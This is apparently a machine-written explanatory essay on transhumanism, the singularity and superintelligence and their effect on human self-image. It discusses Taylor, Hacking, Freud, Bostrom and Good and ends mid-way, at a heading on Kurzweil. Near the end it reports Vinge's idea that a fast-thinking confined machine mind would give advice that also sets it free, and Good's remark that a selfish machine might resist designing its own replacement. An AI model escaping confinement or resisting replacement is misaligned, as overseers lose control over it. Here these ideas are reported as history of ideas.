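# How transhumanism, the singularity and superintelligence shape the way people see themselves

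## Three ideas about the future and how such ideas can change a self-image

Transhumanism, the technological singularity and superintelligence are ideas about how advanced technology may change human beings and their place in the world. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome present human constraints such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The singularity is a point at which technological change driven by greater-than-human intelligence becomes too fast or too strange to predict. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the mid-twentieth century, only a few scientists and readers of science fiction speculated about them. By 2026, the heads of large companies were using these terms to describe the present.

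Each of the three ideas includes a view of what a human being is, although people mostly argue about them as forecasts, or as plans to support or oppose. Transhumanists see present humanity as a work in progress. Those who expect a singularity tend to see present humanity as a stage in a longer story, and those who expect superintelligence see the human mind as one that other minds can surpass. Each idea can therefore serve as a frame, a set of ideas people use to judge which features of a situation matter and what to compare them with. Such a frame may affect people's self-understanding, which is what they take a human being, and themselves, to be, including what they think gives a human life its worth. Whether it does, and whether it should, are harder questions than how to define the terms.

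### What the words mean and where they came from

People can accept some of these ideas without accepting all three. Transhumanism is a view about what people should do, the singularity is an event, and a superintelligence is a kind of mind. A transhumanist may want longer and healthier lives and have no interest in thinking machines. Someone else may expect superintelligence and dread it, or expect it to arrive so gradually that no singularity happens.

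Still, the three ideas overlap a good deal. The intelligence explosion links superintelligence to the singularity. It is a feedback loop in which machines improve the design of machines, so that capability grows faster and faster. In the best-known accounts, the arrival of superintelligence sets off the singularity. The idea of the posthuman connects transhumanism to both. A posthuman is a possible being that descends from humans or that humans make, and whose capacities far exceed any present human's. It could be a person with a re-engineered body, a mind copied from a brain to a computer ("uploading"), or an artificial intelligence with no human past.

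In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) reports a distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanism, which aims to improve bodies, and "silicon-based" transhumanism, which is about minds in machines. Farman thinks the second is the core of the movement. Its central claim is that a mind is fundamentally information. If that is right, a computer could carry a mind as well as a brain can, and a mind would not need a biological body.

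These ideas date from the 1950s. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, and in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The British statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Around the same time Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher who had been thinking about death since he was in hospital with war wounds, proposed freezing the dead until science could revive them. His second book, *Man into Superman* (1972), introduced the word "transhuman" to people drawn to that proposal. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who took the name FM-2030, set out a politics for them in *Upwingers* (1973) and later wrote a manifesto, *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989).

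The transhumanist movement took shape in California in the 1980s. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the journal *Extropy* in 1988, whose title was meant as the opposite of entropy. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge published the essay that spread the idea of the singularity online. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dated the singularity to 2045, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew attention to the dangers of superintelligent machines.

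The predicted dates have since moved closer. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, a little more cautiously, that humanity was in its foothills. All three help build the technology, and other technologists have long doubted that any such event will come. But people who accept these claims have to fit the singularity into the life they are already living, which Vinge's readers did not have to do in 1993.

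### Posthumans and posthumanists

The word "posthuman" often causes confusion because two groups use it for nearly opposite purposes. Transhumanists hope to become posthuman, or at least to let others do so. Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities whose members reject the picture of the human as a separate, self-governing rational mind. They do not share the transhumanist hope for better bodies. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles is among the best known of them.

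Critical posthumanists criticize humanism, which Farman describes as a tradition that took form under that name in the early nineteenth century. Humanists held that people, unlike the rest of nature, have reason and self-awareness and are free to make their own laws and history. Critics objected that this supposedly universal human left most humans out. Men barred women from politics on the ground that women had less reason, and Europeans enslaved or dispossessed peoples whom they did not count as fully human. Critics also argued that setting humanity apart from nature encouraged people to plunder it. Critical posthumanists conclude that humanism was wrong from the start to describe people as rational and self-governing.

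Most transhumanists like the humanist idea of a human being and want to take it further, with better reasoning, firmer control and a longer life. This explains the gibe, reported by Farman, that transhumanism is "humanism on steroids". Transhumanists think the arrival of the posthuman depends on technology, while critical posthumanists think nothing needs to arrive, because people never were what humanists took them to be.

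The distinction is sometimes unclear. Farman points out that transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage but also predict a clean break, after which machine intelligence makes humans obsolete. When they predict this, they too deny that anything about the human is sacred, which is probably why the confusion persists.

### How a description can change the people described

A new theory about people can change them, unlike a new theory about the planets, because people hear what others say about them and sometimes act on it.

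The philosopher Charles Taylor worked out the most general version of this thought. In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man", he argues that words for emotions do more than label feelings people already have. People who acquire a subtler vocabulary often come to have a subtler emotional life. A good novel may show readers an emotion they had no idea of, and there is no neat line between learning to recognise it and becoming able to feel it. But Taylor also argues that people cannot make just any self-description true by adopting it, and that others may fairly judge a cherished one to be in bad faith or plain wrong.

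The remaining claim is that humans are self-interpreting animals. A person's feelings and purposes consist partly of how that person understands them, so understanding oneself more clearly also changes the self. Taylor did not invent this idea. *Self-interpreting animals* (Taylor, 2012), an older essay reissued online that year, traces it through Heidegger, Gadamer and Habermas. The version in the earlier essay adds a condition that a clearer explanation changes behaviour only if the person adopts it as a self-interpretation.

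Taylor's second example helps to show how far the claim goes. The heavens are the same whether or not people have Newton's mechanics, but bargaining exists only where people have words for its moves. According to reports on which Taylor relies, the traditional Japanese village ran on unanimous consensus and had no place for two separate parties who open talks, make offers and break them off. The villagers therefore had a different practice, not bargaining under another name. Ideas about what a human being is seem to resemble both cases in part. A change of vocabulary will not add a neuron or a year of life, but it might well change what people count as a wasted year or as a lapse to be ashamed of.

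The philosopher Ian Hacking says more than Taylor about where new descriptions come from and how they take hold. In what Hacking calls the "looping effect", a classification changes the people classified, who then change the classification. The main example in *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it. More and more unhappy people showed the symptoms, at first the expected ones and then stranger ones. Early patients had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was 17. Doctors added the new symptoms to the diagnosis, and therapists tried to draw out further personalities. In 1986 Hacking confidently predicted that there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities as there were for gay people, but visited one in 1991.

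Hacking thinks it is fruitless to ask whether the doctors discovered these people or produced them. He asks a more modest question, whether multiple personality was a way to be a person at a given time. In 1955 it was not. Nobody experienced themselves or dealt with family and employers in that way, but by 1985 some people did. Believers and sceptics about the diagnosis can both accept this. *Making Up People*, the essay version of the lecture in the London Review of Books, applies the same test to high-functioning autism. That case differs because such people surely existed in 1950, although they could not yet understand themselves under that description.

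Hacking also insists that a name does not change people by itself. He lists five elements: the classification, the people, the institutions (clinics, conferences, afternoon talk shows), the experts, and what experts and the public take themselves to know. He warned against expecting any two cases to unfold in the same way, and he gave up the idea that there is a special class of "human kinds" that behave like this. The London Review of Books essay also mentions a rival view that only treatments change people, and ideas do not.

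That should make anyone cautious about generalizing from multiple personality to "the human being". Psychiatrists diagnose particular people and then treat them, whereas a claim such as "humans are slow biological computers" covers everyone, and no clinic uses it to diagnose or treat people.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 for the visions of a good society that go with a nation's scientific projects. Their 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, collects cases from Austrian nuclear power to Korean stem cell research. By then Jasanoff had redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne note in their 2025 review, *Shaping the future*, that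 the new definition covers companies and social movements as well as states. Unlike a daydream, an imaginary has money and organisations behind it. According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, governments use an imagined future to justify investment, and the resulting advances in turn strengthen their claim to be good stewards of the public interest.

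Transhumanism fits this definition well, since it has associations, declarations and wealthy backers. The fear of superintelligence fits badly, because the definition covers only futures that people want. Researchers have also mostly applied the concept to other topics. Hendriks and colleagues reviewed 306 articles and found that energy was by far the most common topic. The link between shared visions and individual identity is one of the four dimensions in Jasanoff's framework, but few articles dealt with race, gender or sexual identity, and those that did often focused mainly on something other than imaginaries. The concept therefore helps explain how a picture of the future gains institutional support, but it is much less useful for explaining how that picture affects a particular person.

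### One loop, step by step

For example, a fifty-five-year-old bookkeeper who has never thought much about memory might hear from a colleague that the mind is a computer.

The idea has a respectable history in cybernetics, whose founders studied both animals and machines after the Second World War as systems that adjust their behaviour to incoming signals. Farman's simplest example is a thermostat, which on this view is aware of itself in a limited sense. At that level, the claim is an abstract one about how any system handles information, and we can't infer from it whether a bookkeeper has a good memory.

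But the bookkeeper adopts the vocabulary without the theory, calling memory "storage" and thinking "processing", and starts making comparisons with machines. Last year, after forgetting a client's name, the bookkeeper thought of a sister who also forgets names, and felt fine. This year the bookkeeper thinks of a phone, which has never lost a name. The new comparison is based on speed and exact retrieval, and the bookkeeper is poor at both by that standard, as everyone is. The comparison leaves out the bookkeeper's ability to tell from the look of a set of accounts that a client is in trouble at home.

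After the bookkeeper's opinion changes, their behavior changes too. They look things up instead of trying to remember them, buy an app that times recall to the millisecond, and keep quiet in meetings until the figures are on the screen. Perhaps their unaided recall gets worse from lack of practice. At the least, they have fewer chances to find out that it was adequate. They now go through the day as if they were a slow machine among fast ones, which by Hacking's modest test is a way to be a person.

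The loop closes when the change in people alters the description that prompted it. The makers of the app collect scores from thousands of such customers, publish averages by age and sell an improved version. They are now the experts, their company is the institution, and "memory" starts to mean whatever the app measures. Meanwhile, "the mind is a computer" has moved far from its meaning in cybernetics. The next person hears it as a claim that the mind is an old computer, short of storage and due for an upgrade.

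Every one of these steps can fail. The bookkeeper may try out the words and find that they do not fit, which is the constraint Taylor would expect. People whom experts classify sometimes fight back and take over the classification themselves. The London Review of Books essay lists this among the forces that shape kinds of people and gives gay pride as the famous case. Or the bookkeeper may use the phone as earlier bookkeepers used a filing cabinet, and draw no conclusion about anybody's mind. The loop could run whether or not the mind really is a computer. Experiments, rather than philosophy, would have to settle whether it runs in actual people.

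### The series of blows to human pride

Writers on artificial intelligence still use a much older account of how ideas change humanity's picture of itself. In an essay published in 1917 and in English as *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (Freud, 1920), Sigmund Freud argued that science had wounded human self-love three times.

The first wound was cosmological. People had believed that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe and had taken this as a sign of its dominance, until Copernicus's theory won general acceptance. The second was biological. People had set themselves apart from animals, denying that animals could reason and claiming immortal souls for themselves, until Darwin and others undermined this separation. The third, which Freud thought the most painful, was psychological. Much of mental life happens outside consciousness, so "the Ego is not master in its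 own house".

Freud's essay uses this series of blows to explain why people feel an aversion to psychoanalysis, which he says also hurts their pride. On that account, a critic's disbelief is a symptom of hurt pride. Anyone who announces a further blow can argue the same way, and claim that people who doubt that machines will surpass them are only reacting to the insult. The argument is poor in either case, since people can resent a claim that is also false.

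Several writers have added the machine to the list, including the historian Bruce Mazlish in a 1993 book. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, Mazlish held that people differ from machines only in degree, that they will soon stop thinking of themselves as separate from what they build, and that a new species, *Homo comboticus*, may replace "precomputer Man". In Kirkus Reviews' *The Fourth Discontinuity*, the reviewer found the book provocative but ultimately unconvincing. Mazlish's emphasis differs slightly from Freud's, because a discontinuity is a gap that people imagine between themselves and something else, and closing it need not be humiliating.

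Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, puts Alan Turing fourth on the list. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he argues that computing has ended humans' privileged position as the only beings that reason and process information skilfully. Artificial intelligence does seem to belong on the list. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) suggests that AI unsettles people more than other technologies do because its makers try to build machines with a feature central to how humans see themselves, as "feeling, thinking, intelligent beings".

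The trouble is at the other end of the series, with Copernicus. Danielson (2001), a scholar of English literature, surveyed earlier natural philosophy in *The great Copernican cliché* and found that the centre of the cosmos was considered a low place, a "cosmic sump" in his words, rather than a place of honour. He reports that Copernicus's followers thought the new astronomy raised the earth to join the dance of the stars. The physicist Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, adds the example of Dante, who put hell in the earth's innermost core and heaven as far from it as possible. In that scheme, moving the earth away from the centre was a promotion for humanity. According to a 2009 chapter by Danielson, quoted on the web page *Dennis R. Danielson on Heliocentrism as a Promotion*, some contemporaries found this scandalous, and Copernicus took pains to improve the reputation of the centre,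 where he had placed the sun.

The story of humanity's demotion came later. Singham finds it in some writers from 1650 onward and says it had fully taken hold by the late eighteenth century. According to the Physics Today page for Singham's article, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and the astronomer Carl Sagan both repeated it in the twentieth century. According to Patheos' *What is man that you are mindful of him…?*, Danielson also hints at a motive, which is that a story in which science dethrones humanity makes the modern people who tell it look rather grand.

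In *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, a letter to the same magazine, Azaroff (2008) disputes this revision and accuses Singham of leaving out facts that favour the popular account. But their disagreement is largely about how the Catholic Church received the theory, not about whether people valued being at the centre. A better defence of Freud would be that the essay describes a naive belief, the impression of someone who looks around and sees a circle of sky, while Danielson's evidence comes from learned writers. It is hard to know what a ploughman in 1500 felt about the earth's position.

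Even so, the objection seriously weakens the case for the first blow, and with it the habit of arguing from three past humiliations to a fourth, though it doesn't affect the cases of Darwin or Freud's unconscious. It shows that a change of place humiliates people only if they believe the old place ranked high. Danielson has pressed this distinction in talks and papers. *The Great Copernican Cliché*, a lecture in January 2001, criticised the equation of geocentrism, a belief about where the earth is, with anthropocentrism, a belief about how much humans matter. The demotion story may itself have taught people to rank the centre high. Generations of schoolchildren have learned that the centre was a place of honour and that humanity lost it, and some of them presumably feel smaller for it. If so, inaccurate history has changed how people see themselves, in the kind of loop Hacking describes.

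Many people already think that intelligence is what makes humans special, so being overtaken by more intelligent machines could hurt in a way that Copernicus's astronomy did not. Earlier changes in how humans saw their place give little reason to expect either that it will hurt or that people will get over it.

### Where the positions part

The cases for transhumanism, the singularity and superintelligence are each strongest in their supporters' own terms. Religious thinkers and bioconservatives oppose radical enhancement because they think it would damage something valuable in human nature as it is. Other critics, including critical posthumanists, think the three ideas begin from a false picture of the human being. Others look at who promotes the ideas and see a substitute religion or a bid for money and power.

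They disagree on three questions. The first is whether a changed or artificial successor would still be one of us, which is mainly a matter for philosophical argument. The second is whether these ideas actually change how people see themselves, as Taylor and Hacking give reason to suspect. Psychologists and pollsters have begun to collect evidence on this. The third is whether the things people prize are still worth doing if machines overtake people at them. Some evidence comes from the experience of people whom machines have already overtaken, including professional players of the board game Go and, in 2026, mathematicians.

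## The transhumanist view: human nature can and should be improved

Julian Huxley's 1957 essay "Transhumanism" compares the human species to someone suddenly made managing director of "the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked and without being able to refuse the job. Huxley argues that people now steer the future of life on earth whether they mean to or not, so they should find out what they are capable of. He thought that even the luckiest people live far below their capacity. He called human life so far "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance", and thought knowledge could raise people above it.

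Huxley's methods are mild compared with implants and gene editing. He wants better education, less ugly towns, slower population growth and techniques for reaching spiritual peace, which he thinks people could learn as they learn tennis. He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Yet a few lines later he looks forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's, and he never explains how people could change that much and remain what they are.

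### From a hope to a programme

Max More, co-founder of the journal *Extropy*, set out the modern movement's outlook in the *Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times in the 1990s. The 1998 version lists seven: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Under the first, More calls for an indefinite lifespan and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on self-development. Huxley had written about a duty of the whole species, whereas More writes about individuals who direct their own lives and want no authority, including nature, to decide how they live.

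The Transhumanist Declaration is more guarded. An international group drafted it in 1998, and Humanity+ adopted a revised version in 2009. It sets out the hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to one planet. It also warns that people could misuse new technologies and lose most of what they value. It supports wide individual choice over whether and how to enhance oneself, and extends moral concern to animals and any future artificial minds.

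### Bostrom's argument

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom (2008) argues that a posthuman life could be good for the person living it. He counts a being as posthuman if at least one of its general capacities far exceeds the present human range. He considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which for him includes appreciating music and jokes), and feeling, by which he means enjoying life and responding fittingly to people and events. Someone still healthy and active at 170 would count as posthuman even if ordinary in every other way. Bostrom sets aside whether any of this is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

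Transhumanists argue that some ways of living require better health or a greater capacity for thought or feeling than any human now has, and that some of these would be very good. They conclude that people who could come to live such a good life, and still be themselves, can have reason to want it.

The first step in the argument is hard to deny, since people with longer lives and greater mental capacities could do and experience more. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. Surely some of that land is worth having. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good. He grants that others would be wretched, so he can accept a sceptic's point that unexplored country also contains deserts.

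The second step matters most, and it depends on extrapolation. People already pay for better health and thinking when they buy air bags, schooling and coffee. Bostrom then considers people who have the most of some capacity, since they should be the best judges of whether more is worth having. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would give up none of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom believes gifted musicians are, if anything, keener to improve than people with no ear for music. If every gain up to the top of the human range is worth having, it would be strange for gains beyond it to be worthless.

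That last thought is persuasive for levels just beyond the human maximum, but less so for levels far beyond it, because gains can shrink while still being worth something, or can start to require people to give up other things they care about. The evidence from the patients shows that very old people want to go on living, even in poor health, but not that they would still want to at 170. The point about musicians is anecdotal, as Bostrom admits, and he mentions in a footnote that some people may instead become good because they were unusually keen to begin with. He claims only that the argument makes his conclusion plausible and that better information could overturn it, and it seems fair to accept it on those terms.

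The third step depends on the person surviving the change. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but Bloggs would lose his memories, aims and personality, so it is doubtful that he would gain anything. Becoming posthuman could be different if people chose each step freely, changed gradually, added new abilities without losing old ones, and kept their memories and many of their friends. Bostrom compares this to growing up, since adults have far greater capacities than infants and nobody thinks it bad for a child to become an adult. The comparison works best for slow changes to a living person, and its implications for uploading are much less clear.

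### The reversal test, applied to lifespan

Many people feel at once that much longer lives would be a bad thing. They may have good reasons, or they may just be used to lives of the present length. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to tell. They were worried about status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a swap, and about 90 per cent kept what they had. (Simple attachment could explain that result, as they note, but other studies are harder to explain away.)

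Their test is to ask anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse whether decreasing it would also make things worse. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present amount is better than a larger or smaller one. Most amounts are not like that, so that person has to explain why this one is.

If someone thinks 40 more years of healthy life would be bad, we can ask whether 40 fewer would be good. Hardly anyone will say yes, and those who say no have to explain why the present length is best. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics raised many doubts about longer lives and then wondered whether longevity had already increased too much. It said it would not favour undoing the increase, without pursuing the question further. Bostrom and Ord think it should have given an argument.

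Someone could oppose longer lives on the grounds that evolution has already found the best lifespan, though natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, and those need not make for good lives. They could also object that the change would be too disruptive, since pensions and careers assume that people die at about the age they do now. Bostrom and Ord address disruption with a second test. In it, an environmental hazard is about to shorten healthy lives, and people can slow ageing by just enough to cancel its effect. Most would do so. Years later the hazard disappears, and people are set to live longer than before. Anyone who thinks it would be absurd for them to take up heavy smoking to return to the old lifespan seems to accept longer lives, at least when they arrive without a further decision.

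The test is a good one, but its force depends on the size of the change, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose that a healthy life now lasts 80 years, and that the value of a lifespan rises steadily to a single best length and then falls at the same rate. Someone who rejects both one more year and one fewer must believe that the best length is within six months of 80, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Someone who rejects both 40 more years and 40 fewer need only believe that it is between 60 and 100, which would not be suspicious.

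A transhumanist can respond by asking about one year at a time, and a person who says yes to every extra year will eventually reach 120. But people may reasonably stop saying yes at some point, so the test makes a much better case for the next few years of healthy life than for a thousand. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it. Some opponents of enhancement may pass the test. Bostrom and Ord concede that one of them could be the philosopher Michael Sandel, who would like parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

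### Valuing what is already there

The main objection to all this is that people can value a trait because it is already part of what they are, even if a better one is available. The left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view of this kind without relying on religion or the wisdom of nature. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain it with a statue. If Michelangelo could have made something even more beautiful than his David, but only by destroying the David for its stone, Cohen's view implies that he should have left it alone. On this view, a valuable thing deserves protection as the particular thing it is, and people who would always trade it for something slightly better don't really value it.

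Cohen thought the same about human beings. He imagined a man gradually replacing his own defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and found the scene "ghastly". He would not even have wanted to remove all of humanity's bad traits, such as envy, because they are part of the whole that people cherish as their own. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen also held that people should take some things as they come and not try to shape them, an idea that Sandel and many religious writers develop much further.

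If Cohen is right, a person can answer the reversal test. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Nobody should think the new children make up for the ones he lost. Similarly, making people more or less intelligent might damage existing ways of life worth keeping, so someone could oppose both without being irrational. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh the loss.

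Pugh and colleagues reply that Cohen's principle supports some enhancements, most clearly longer life. Ageing destroys memory, hearing and strength that people already have and value, and death destroys the person. Taking a drug that prevented this would be like replacing the worn stonework on an old building. Cohen accepted that his Oxford college could change as long as it remained the college it was, and they think the same is true of people.

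This seems right about ageing. It is less helpful to someone who wants new senses or ten times the intelligence, since those changes would not conserve anything. Cohen's view gives people a reason to make such changes slowly and to regret what they lose, but not a reason to refuse them every time.

In a more personal version of the objection, critics say that wanting to overcome one's limits through technology shows a failure to accept oneself, or even self-hatred. Bostrom answers that his paper makes no claims about what the wish expresses. That is a fair answer in an argument about whether posthuman lives could be good, but even if the argument succeeds completely, it leaves open how transhumanism affects the people who believe it now.

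### The self as a project

Transhumanists see a bad knee, a poor memory and a quick temper as faults that somebody may one day be able to fix. On this view, people's bodies, and to some extent their characters, are unfinished projects, and limits once put down to the human condition are problems to solve. In Bostrom's story of someone becoming posthuman, a minor knee ailment is cured early on, and then the person's concentration improves, followed by their wit and their warmth towards loved ones. In his *Letter from Utopia* (2007), an imagined posthuman challenges the people of today to transform themselves and "grow up".

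People who hold this view say that it gives them hope and a sense of agency. In an essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with continued health and vigour, though he admits they might have turned into "rigid old grumps". The view may also free people from fatalism about ageing. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. He suspects that the first question prompted people to show that they had come to terms with death, while the second felt more like a real choice. If he is right, many people already want what transhumanists want but are a little embarrassed to say so. The mention of diet and exercise may also have made respondents picture a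 healthier old age.

The effects are more mixed for disability. Someone who sees paralysis as an engineering problem may press for better treatments and devices rather than accept that nothing can be done. But Bostrom reports that most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living, although many able-bodied people predict that they would rather die. He uses this to argue that 90-year-olds are better judges than the young of whether life at 90 is worth having. The finding is equally a reason not to see another person's limits only as defects. Someone who thinks of the body as faulty equipment can easily miss that a person who wants to walk again may also have a good life without walking.

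Critics charge that transhumanism breeds dissatisfaction. Huxley would have agreed, but he thought dissatisfaction could do good. He believed that much of the world's unrest came from people learning that hunger and disease were curable, and he called it "a beneficent unrest". He expected more of it once people realised that they need not put up with "sub-standard fulfillment" either. But while hungry people can be fed today, nobody can yet live to 170 in good health, so unrest about the length of human life may not achieve anything useful.

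Bostrom adds to the worry with a remark in defence of enhancement. If people normally matured into posthumans, he says, we would see the failure to do so as a misfortune, just as we do when a child fails to develop adult abilities. Someone who applied this to themselves would have to think of every adult now alive as a case of arrested development. But wanting to improve need not make people unhappy with what they are now, and musicians who badly want to get better often love playing at their current level. Still, people may have some contentment to lose. Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which satisfaction with life rose slightly from people's twenties to their eighties, so most people seem to accept getting older.

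### The charge of eugenics

Huxley's wish to improve humanity included support for eugenics. In the 1930s and 1940s he favoured sterilising people he considered mentally defective, and he worried that the poorest classes were having too many children. He was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, shortly after he published "Transhumanism". He was also a prominent opponent of Nazi race theory, and co-wrote a book against it in 1935. "Transhumanism" does not propose selective breeding, but it does say that "quality of people, not mere quantity" should be the aim. Although Huxley goes on to speak only of limiting population growth, readers who know his record have reason to suspect that the phrase has a eugenic meaning.

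Modern transhumanists reply that they reject state control over who may have children, which is what made eugenics monstrous. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as wanting enhancements to be widely available, with individuals free to choose for themselves and parents normally free to choose for their children. Bostrom also separates how well a life goes from the moral status of the person living it, and assumes for the sake of argument that humans and posthumans would have equal status.

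Transhumanists insist on personal choice, which answers the charge of state coercion, and it is unfair to treat them as if they wanted forced sterilisation. Their insistence on choice does not fully answer the worry that they still rank human traits and hope for fewer of the lower-ranked ones. Parents choose for children who have no say, and private choices can add up to strong social pressure. Some defenders of enhancement also go beyond defending choice. Bostrom and Ord note that the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents have an obligation to select the best children they can. The obligation is moral rather than legal, but on his view parents who decline are doing something wrong.

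### Where AI now fits

The posthumans in Bostrom's 2008 paper are changed human beings, and he describes them with little mention of AI. By 2026 many transhumanists had come to see AI as the most likely way to become posthuman. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with it. In a 2026 working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing. Counting only the interests of people already alive, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking, though he often favours a short pause before full deployment. Max More had already argued against pausing AI development in 2023.

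Huxley asked people to take charge of their own development, and More made self-direction a principle. Patients who consent to surgery also make a choice, but someone else does the work, which changes the project somewhat. A more defensive reason for enhancement is to preserve what people value now as technology changes the world around them. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher starts from Cohen's conservatism and argues that enhancement may be essential to preserving our present values. On that view, people might have to change themselves a good deal to keep living roughly as they do now.

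## The singularity view: humanity as a stage in the growth of intelligence

Transhumanists want people to direct their own development, whereas people who expect a singularity think machines will soon do most of the developing and humanity's role is to get them started. Their case for the singularity depends on a short argument.

### The last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument assumes that people can build one. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine would be better at it than the people who built it, and could build a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good, a statistician, thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The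 first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one is sound, at least if the machine has the time and equipment its builders had and there is still room for improvement. But it doesn't follow that there would be an explosion. Suppose the first machine's successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20. Good also had to assume that the improvements do not shrink or slow down too much, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't imply this.

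Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already predicted an "explosion" after which people would no longer have to work. He thought it might end in utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

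Good's 1965 paper still assumes that the machine would serve people. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good still gave people the advantage in imagination. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### A wall across the future

Vernor Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, and that the human era would end soon after it appeared. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

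Vinge explained the speed of the change by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. He had noticed the effect on fellow science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

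Vinge's singularity is a limit on what people can foresee, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. He distinguished a mind like ours running very fast from a better kind of mind, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. But he thought even a sped-up human mind would be hard to confine. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers, he argued, would over the years come up with helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free.

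Vinge thought the singularity could come from machines or from people amplifying their own intelligence with better interfaces, networks or biology. He had hoped the second route would be safer, but ended up unsure. Enhanced people might form a sinister elite, and since humans have a long history of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind well. Even this prospect unsettled him, because the singularity "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being". Minds that could copy parts of themselves, or merge with others for a task, would not have the kind of selves people are used to. He suspected that ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such minds either, because those ideas also depend on separate, stable minds that communicate slowly.

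He also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Computers would become very powerful, the improvement in hardware would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

### Kurzweil's long curve

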